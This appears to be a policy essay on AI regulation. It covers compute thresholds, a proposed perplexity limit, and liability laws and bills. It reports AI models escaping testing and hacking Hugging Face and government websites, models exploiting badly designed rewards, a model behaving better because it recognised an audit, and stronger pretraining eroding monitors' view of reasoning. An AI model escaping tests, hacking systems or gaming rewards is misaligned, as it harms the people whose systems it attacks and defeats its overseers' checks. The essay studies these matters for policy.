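Anthropic's disclosures don't look like avoidance. McCandlish said that many of the models used much less than 10^26, whereas a company trying to stay just under the threshold would want to use nearly that much. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also been asking for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. That would bring more of its own models under the law. In August, OpenAI similarly asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed.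 It asked after its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law had not covered that incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Asking for a stricter law is easier than obeying one, but it would be odd for a company to ask while quietly designing its models to avoid the existing law.

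California's law also places only a light burden on developers. It mainly requires them to publish documents and report incidents, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run has little reason to accept a weaker model to avoid that burden.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

Compute has become a poor guide to ability, so some developers want to measure the model itself. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories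 agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would be voluntary, but they would give developers the same kind of reason to change their designs as a legal threshold does.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p).

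A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss. Developers measure the loss after pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

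Pachocki argues that perplexity sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do, and may warn of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, while it is still easy to stop. Such a warning would have been useful recently, since Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

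That curve may exaggerate the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly due to how it was measured, and that OpenAI accepts its test text was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the trend. He notes, however, that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, because each laboratory divides text into tokens differently and trains on different data. A neutral body could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same text.

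### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

First, it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests.

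| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

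Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity is easy to game. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer could flatten the probabilities so that the right token gets 0.5 but is still the most likely. The perplexity would rise to 2, but if the model always chooses the most likely token, it would write the same text. An auditor could easily reverse this trick, but others are harder to detect, such as changing how fast the model learns near the end of training or adding a second training goal. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so the developer loses almost nothing by making it worse. To score badly on a test of useful abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or deceive the testers.

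Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a more extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, though it could still be very capable. They think auditors would catch anything so blatant, but that if a developer switches to a different training method for other reasons, it may be unclear whether the developer is gaming the measure.

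The third objection is that a limit would shift developers' effort to the parts of training it doesn't measure. Suppose a laboratory's next $100 million would add 10 points of ability if spent on pre-training or 8 if spent on reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't measure. Without a limit, the laboratory spends the money on pre-training. Once it reaches the limit, it can spend the money on reinforcement learning without breaking any rule and still gain 8 points. Progress slows by a fifth, but all of it now comes from the unmeasured part of training.

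The real slowdown might be greater. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models with the same perplexity and found that newer ones improved at about half the rate of the best open models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds for the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because laboratories that could no longer improve pre-training would work harder on everything else.

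### Whether more reinforcement learning would be worse

Kaplan thinks the shift would be dangerous as well as ineffective. Anthropic uses thousands of automated tasks for reinforcement learning, and a model may learn to exploit a badly designed reward instead of doing the task. Such design mistakes matter more when training is more intense. Kaplan also reports that Claude models with stronger pre-training behaved better in automated audits, with scores ranging from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better).

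This evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly admits. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the test. The comparison also doesn't test the most important claim. To test that, Anthropic would have to give a small model much more reinforcement learning until it matched a larger one in ability, and then compare their behaviour.

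OpenAI, however, reasonably worries that models with stronger pre-training can do more without writing out their reasoning, which monitors rely on reading. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, but expects the monitoring models to improve too. If he is wrong, a laboratory that kept improving pre-training would get better-behaved models but lose much of its ability to check their behavior.

A further problem, according to Larsen and colleagues, is that researchers under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A thief, or a company that abandoned the agreement, could then make very rapid progress. They still favour the limit, because it would slow development for a time and the parties could amend it as problems emerged. They would like it to restrict research on pre-training methods as well.

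The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has said it will delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, so it evidently doesn't think every restriction on pre-training is harmful. Kaplan has the better argument against using perplexity as the only limit, since o3 is a clear example of what that limit would miss.

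Kaplan's additions have a drawback, because developers can plan their computation before training but can only forecast a model's perplexity or test scores until they have built it. This would be a bigger problem for a law than for a voluntary agreement. When the California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

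## Which legal remedies change the incentive

A legal remedy protects people only if it changes which design a firm finds most profitable. The table shows how each remedy affects two hypothetical designs, A and B, with amounts in millions of dollars. Design A causes harm of 4, all of which the firm pays for, and costs 1 in compliance (K). Design B causes harm of 6, but the firm's share of that cost (s) is only a quarter. Both designs earn the same revenue (R).

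| Remedy | What it changes | Cost of A to the firm | Cost of B to the firm | Firm builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 5 | 1.5 | B |
| Widen the strict category to include B | K and s for B | 5 | 7 | A |
| Move A into the light category | K and s for A | 1 | 1.5 | A, narrowly |
| Judge B by its function | Chance that B counts as strict | 5 | 1.5 to 7 | A if the chance exceeds 64% |
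| Have an outsider classify both, for a fee of 0.2 | K for both, s for B | 5.2 | 7.2 | A |
| Forbid circumvention, with a penalty of 2 | Chance that B counts as strict, plus the penalty | 5 | 1.5 to 9 | A if the chance exceeds 47% |
| Police names | R for B | 5 | 1.5 | B, unless it loses over 3.5 in revenue |
| Apply full liability however the system is delivered | s for B | 5 | 6 | A |
| Make compliance costs a quarter of expected harm | K for B | 5 | 3 | B |

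### Moving the line, or judging what the system does

Widening the strict category raises B's cost to 7, but the firm can then look for a design C just outside the new boundary. If C causes harm of 8 and the firm pays a quarter of it, C costs the firm 2. The firm builds C, and the public is worse off than it was with B.

Lawmakers can also move A into the light category, much as the FDA did in 2026 for some software that names a single treatment. The firm then builds A, because it bears a quarter of the harm from either design, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. But it goes back to B if B earns over 0.5 more than A. The people A injures also bear the other 3 of its 4 in harm.

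A legal test based on what a system does removes the benefit of relabeling it. The EU Court of Justice applied such a test when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. The firm in the example will still build B if it doubts that a court will look past the label, and if a ruling takes five years, the firm keeps the profits it makes in the meantime. A test that covers every program that influences who gets a job may also cover harmless tools, such as a spreadsheet that a recruiter sorts by exam results.

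Independent classification avoids the delay, because someone other than the developer decides the category before launch. A fee of 0.2 hardly matters to the firm in the example, but it could be the largest legal cost for a start-up whose program can do almost no damage. The classifier may also be lenient if developers choose and pay it.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, offered developers legal protection in return for outside review. If a private body designated by the state's attorney general certified a system, courts would presume that its developer was not liable for harm the system did, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Suppose certification cut the firm's share of A's harm to a quarter. A would then cost 2 and B 1.5, so the firm would still choose B as long as B stayed in the light category.

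A general anti-circumvention clause would let a court ignore any arrangement a firm adopted to escape its duties. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a narrow version, which forbids the largest platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. The AI Act's preamble mentions preventing "circumvention", as Yew and colleagues note, but only in connection with foreign systems.

Such a clause can do damage if it depends on motive alone. The safer version of B does harm of 3, but the firm's motive for choosing it is the same. If a court put that design in the strict category and added a penalty of 2, it would cost the firm 6. The firm would build A instead, and the total cost to society would rise from 3 to 5. American tax law has a better model, which requires a transaction both to have a substantial purpose apart from tax and to change the taxpayer's position in a meaningful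 way. Under a similar test for AI, a court would examine what the added human or the extra layer of software actually does. Aereo's thousands of antennas would probably fail such a test, though the PT Cruiser's removable seats would probably pass.

### Names and disclaimers

Rules on marketing do not change the legal category. When California's DMV ruled that Tesla's "Autopilot" name was misleading, Tesla's compliance costs and its share of the harm changed little. In the example, such a rule moves the firm to design A only if an honest name reduces B's revenue by more than 3.5. The rule may still reduce the harm if users become more attentive, but a company can often find another suggestive name that the regulator has not yet considered.

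Lawmakers can also restrict what a company can disclaim. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would bar chatbot owners from disclaiming liability for misleading or harmful answers that cause demonstrable loss. This would raise s, the firm's share of B's harm. But with A still costing 5, s would have to rise from a quarter to more than five-sixths before the firm changed its choice. Removing a disclaimer alone is unlikely to raise it that far, because the injured person would still have to prove the case.

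### Liability that ignores the form of delivery

If the firm pays for all the harm whichever design it builds, B costs 6 and A costs 5, so it builds A. It would still choose the safer version of B, because that would cost only 3. This remedy distinguishes the two versions of B more clearly than any other in the table, and no one has to judge the firm's motives. The EU's new directive moves in this direction by covering software regardless of how the developer supplies it. Several American bills would do the same for some systems. For example, the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) would declare a chatbot a product in certain lawsuits, and a Georgia bill would treat generative AI as personal property in some cases involving minors, according to Anguiano's *AI Liability and Product Safety* (2026).

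In practice, liability never covers all the harm, so suppose the firm pays the same share s of the harm from either design. A then costs the firm 1 + 4s and B costs 6s, so A is cheaper only if s is more than a half. Below that, choosing B saves the firm more in compliance costs than it adds in damages.

Liability may not change a small developer's choice of design, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of one serious accident, which would cost 40 with A and 60 with B, and the company's assets are worth 20. An accident would bankrupt the company with either design, so its expected payment is 2 for both. Including compliance, A costs 3 and B costs 2, so the company builds B. Compulsory insurance would restore the incentive if the insurer could tell the designs apart and charge more for B, but some small developers couldn't then afford cover.

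Duties that rise gradually with risk also remove the jump at the boundary. If compliance always costs a quarter of the expected harm, B's compliance cost is 1.5. This alone doesn't change the incentive, because the firm still pays for only a quarter of B's harm and all of A's. If the firm is instead liable for the same share s of the harm from either design, A costs 1 + 4s and B costs 1.5 + 6s, so A is always cheaper.

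Risk is hard to measure, so lawmakers usually use something easier to quantify, such as computation or weight. Even a gradual scale then rewards a firm for changing that number. If Japan's fuel targets had loosened gradually as weight increased, cars would not have clustered at particular weights, but carmakers would still have had a reason to build heavier ones.

### Clear rules against flexible standards

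Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, says AI developers need "predictable standards" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). She proposes a list of conditions that a developer can check in advance, which lawyers would call rules. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce (2026) similarly objected to a liability bill because companies could not tell how broadly it applied.

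The safer version of B shows how they could be right. It would cost the firm 0.75 in the light category and 4 in the strict one. If the firm can earn only 2 from it, the firm will not launch it when the chance that a court will choose the strict category is more than about 38 per cent. If customers would have gained more from the product than it would have cost society, the uncertainty has made people worse off.

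Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, defended flexible standards before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He praised the common law, the principles judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A duty of reasonable care sets no precise limit that a firm can stop just short of. If the chance of losing in court rises steadily as a design becomes more dangerous, a gradual incentive replaces the threshold effect without anyone having to write a formula for the risk.

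Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. A rule is therefore worth writing when many people face the same question. This favours a clear rule for CV-scoring programs, which thousands of employers use in much the same way, and a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and gain new abilities every few months. For chatbots, Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability. They want courts to consider which technical choices each outcome would encourage.

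### The RISE Act and other shields

Lummis's own bill would make advisory framing much more profitable. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil lawsuits over an AI system's errors when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. The developer would have to tell professionals how the system can fail, and publish both the instructions that shape its behaviour and a model card describing its training data, tests and limits.

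The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would also lapse if the developer took more than 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, but only for later harm that the missing update caused.

Suppose the documents cost 0.2. If B is a tool for doctors, its cost to the firm falls from 1.5 to 0.2 and, barring recklessness, would stay at 0.2 even if the harm were 60 instead of 6. The firm's saving from avoiding A grows from 3.5 to 4.8. A company choosing between an app for patients and the same program for their doctors would have a strong reason to choose the version for doctors, even if the doctors approved nearly everything it recommended.

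A reasonable argument for the bill is that injured patients can still sue their doctors, which gives doctors and hospitals a reason to buy safer tools. If A and B are both tools for doctors and both have the immunity, well-informed buyers who had to pay for the harm would pay up to 2 more for A. The firm would then build A, because its extra compliance cost is only 1. But this works only if buyers recognise more than half of the difference in harm, and a model card may help them no more than explanations helped clinicians spot a biased program.

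The definition of a learned professional may offer a safeguard, because it requires someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using AI tools. A patient could argue that a doctor who always clicks "accept" does not meet this definition, so the developer has no immunity. Immunity would then depend on the quality of the doctor's review, though the patient would have to prove that the review was inadequate. The question may not arise soon, since AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction in June 2025.

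The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected developers of the largest ("frontier") models from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Developers normally have a reason to stay below a frontier threshold, but this bill would have given them a reason to cross it, because a slightly smaller model would not have qualified for the protection. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee in May 2026.

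### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument. It cited Air Canada, which told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about $812.

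The defence had never worked, so removing it changes little today but prevents a bad incentive from developing. If courts had begun to accept the defence, a developer could have reduced its liability by giving a system more independence and keeping less control over it.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that AB 316 would keep out relevant evidence about the AI system. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. Although AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI system, the developer may still blame the doctor or recruiter who approved the output, and so still has an incentive to add a human to the process.

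### Illinois SB 3590 and Maryland HB 712

Two nearly identical state bills would make developers directly liable for harm from generative AI and from "high-impact" systems, such as those that influence hiring, credit or medical care. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), or SB 3590, uses the terms of product liability but requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In a design-defect case, the injured person would also have to show that a practical alternative design existed. The bill would therefore raise s by less than its title suggests.

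Its best feature is its definition of a high-impact system. A system can qualify "regardless of the number of parameters and supervision structure", so a company can't take it out of the category by using a smaller model or adding a human reviewer. Foreseeable use also counts, so a company that sold a general assistant to schools would gain little by not advertising it for marking students' work.

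The Maryland bill seems weaker on this point. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) says a system that affects important decisions qualifies only if someone uses it, or foreseeably may use it, as a "controlling factor", which is the narrow test Workday has promoted. Under the Illinois text, either use in a decision or being a controlling factor is enough. Generative systems would be covered in both states anyway, so the difference matters most for conventional scoring tools.

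Maryland's bill would change more for people who relied on a system carelessly. In an ordinary negligence case there, a claimant who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Under the bill, someone who lost $100,000 and was 40 per cent at fault could recover $60,000. A developer would then gain less by designing a system that leaves the user to catch its mistakes.

Both bills would also exclude a company that uses or operates a system from the definition of a deployer if it had fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. This would protect small businesses, but a large company could claim the same protection for a specialised tool with 9,000 users. Courts would presume that a product was not defective if its developer had tested it, reduced the risks and disclosed them. The Maryland Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, objected in its *2026 Written Testimony* (2026)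 that this rewards following industry practice even when people still get hurt. The presumption does give developers a reason to test, which is better than an exemption they can earn with a label.

The Illinois bill needs rewording because, read literally, it would make a claimant prove all three of a careless design, an inadequate warning and a broken promise about the product. Maryland's analysts describe these as separate grounds. The Illinois bill was still active in the state Senate in the spring, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows no progress on the Maryland bill beyond a committee hearing in February.

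### Congress and rogue agents

In autumn 2026, after AI agents hacked government websites and outside companies, members of Congress proposed extending liability for what agents do. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide if no human told the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, yet "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. If Weil is right, existing law creates no threat of liability in some of the most serious cases.

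A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the hacking law to make a developer liable, in civil and criminal cases, if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The user of an agent would be liable for knowingly letting it cause damage recklessly. A developer could not protect itself by avoiding tests, because "should have known" covers what the tests would have shown. A user might still prefer not to look too closely at what the agent does, because the user's liability depends on knowing.

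The bill would favour hosted agents that the developer monitors and can shut down. For a company that publishes a model's weights, the outcome would depend on whether a court thought removable safeguards were reasonable. Security companies might also lose tools, since the abilities that help attackers also help these companies find flaws first. Because executives can't insure themselves against prison, criminal penalties would strengthen the incentive in a way that damages can't.

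In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties never accepted the developer's terms of use, so a cap on damages in those terms would not bind them anyway. This proposal is the closest to full liability in the example, and it would push the firm towards A if enough victims could prove their claims. A developer would also pay for some harm that a customer was better placed to prevent. It might respond by checking customers more carefully or refusing to serve small businesses it could not afford to monitor.

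The AI LEAD Act, the 2025 Senate bill that would class AI systems as products, would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. SB 3590 has a similar clause. Retroactive liability removes the kind of reward for launching early that the EU's AI Act offers makers of hiring tools. But it can't improve a design that has already hurt someone, and developers can fairly complain that they didn't know the rule when they made their choices.
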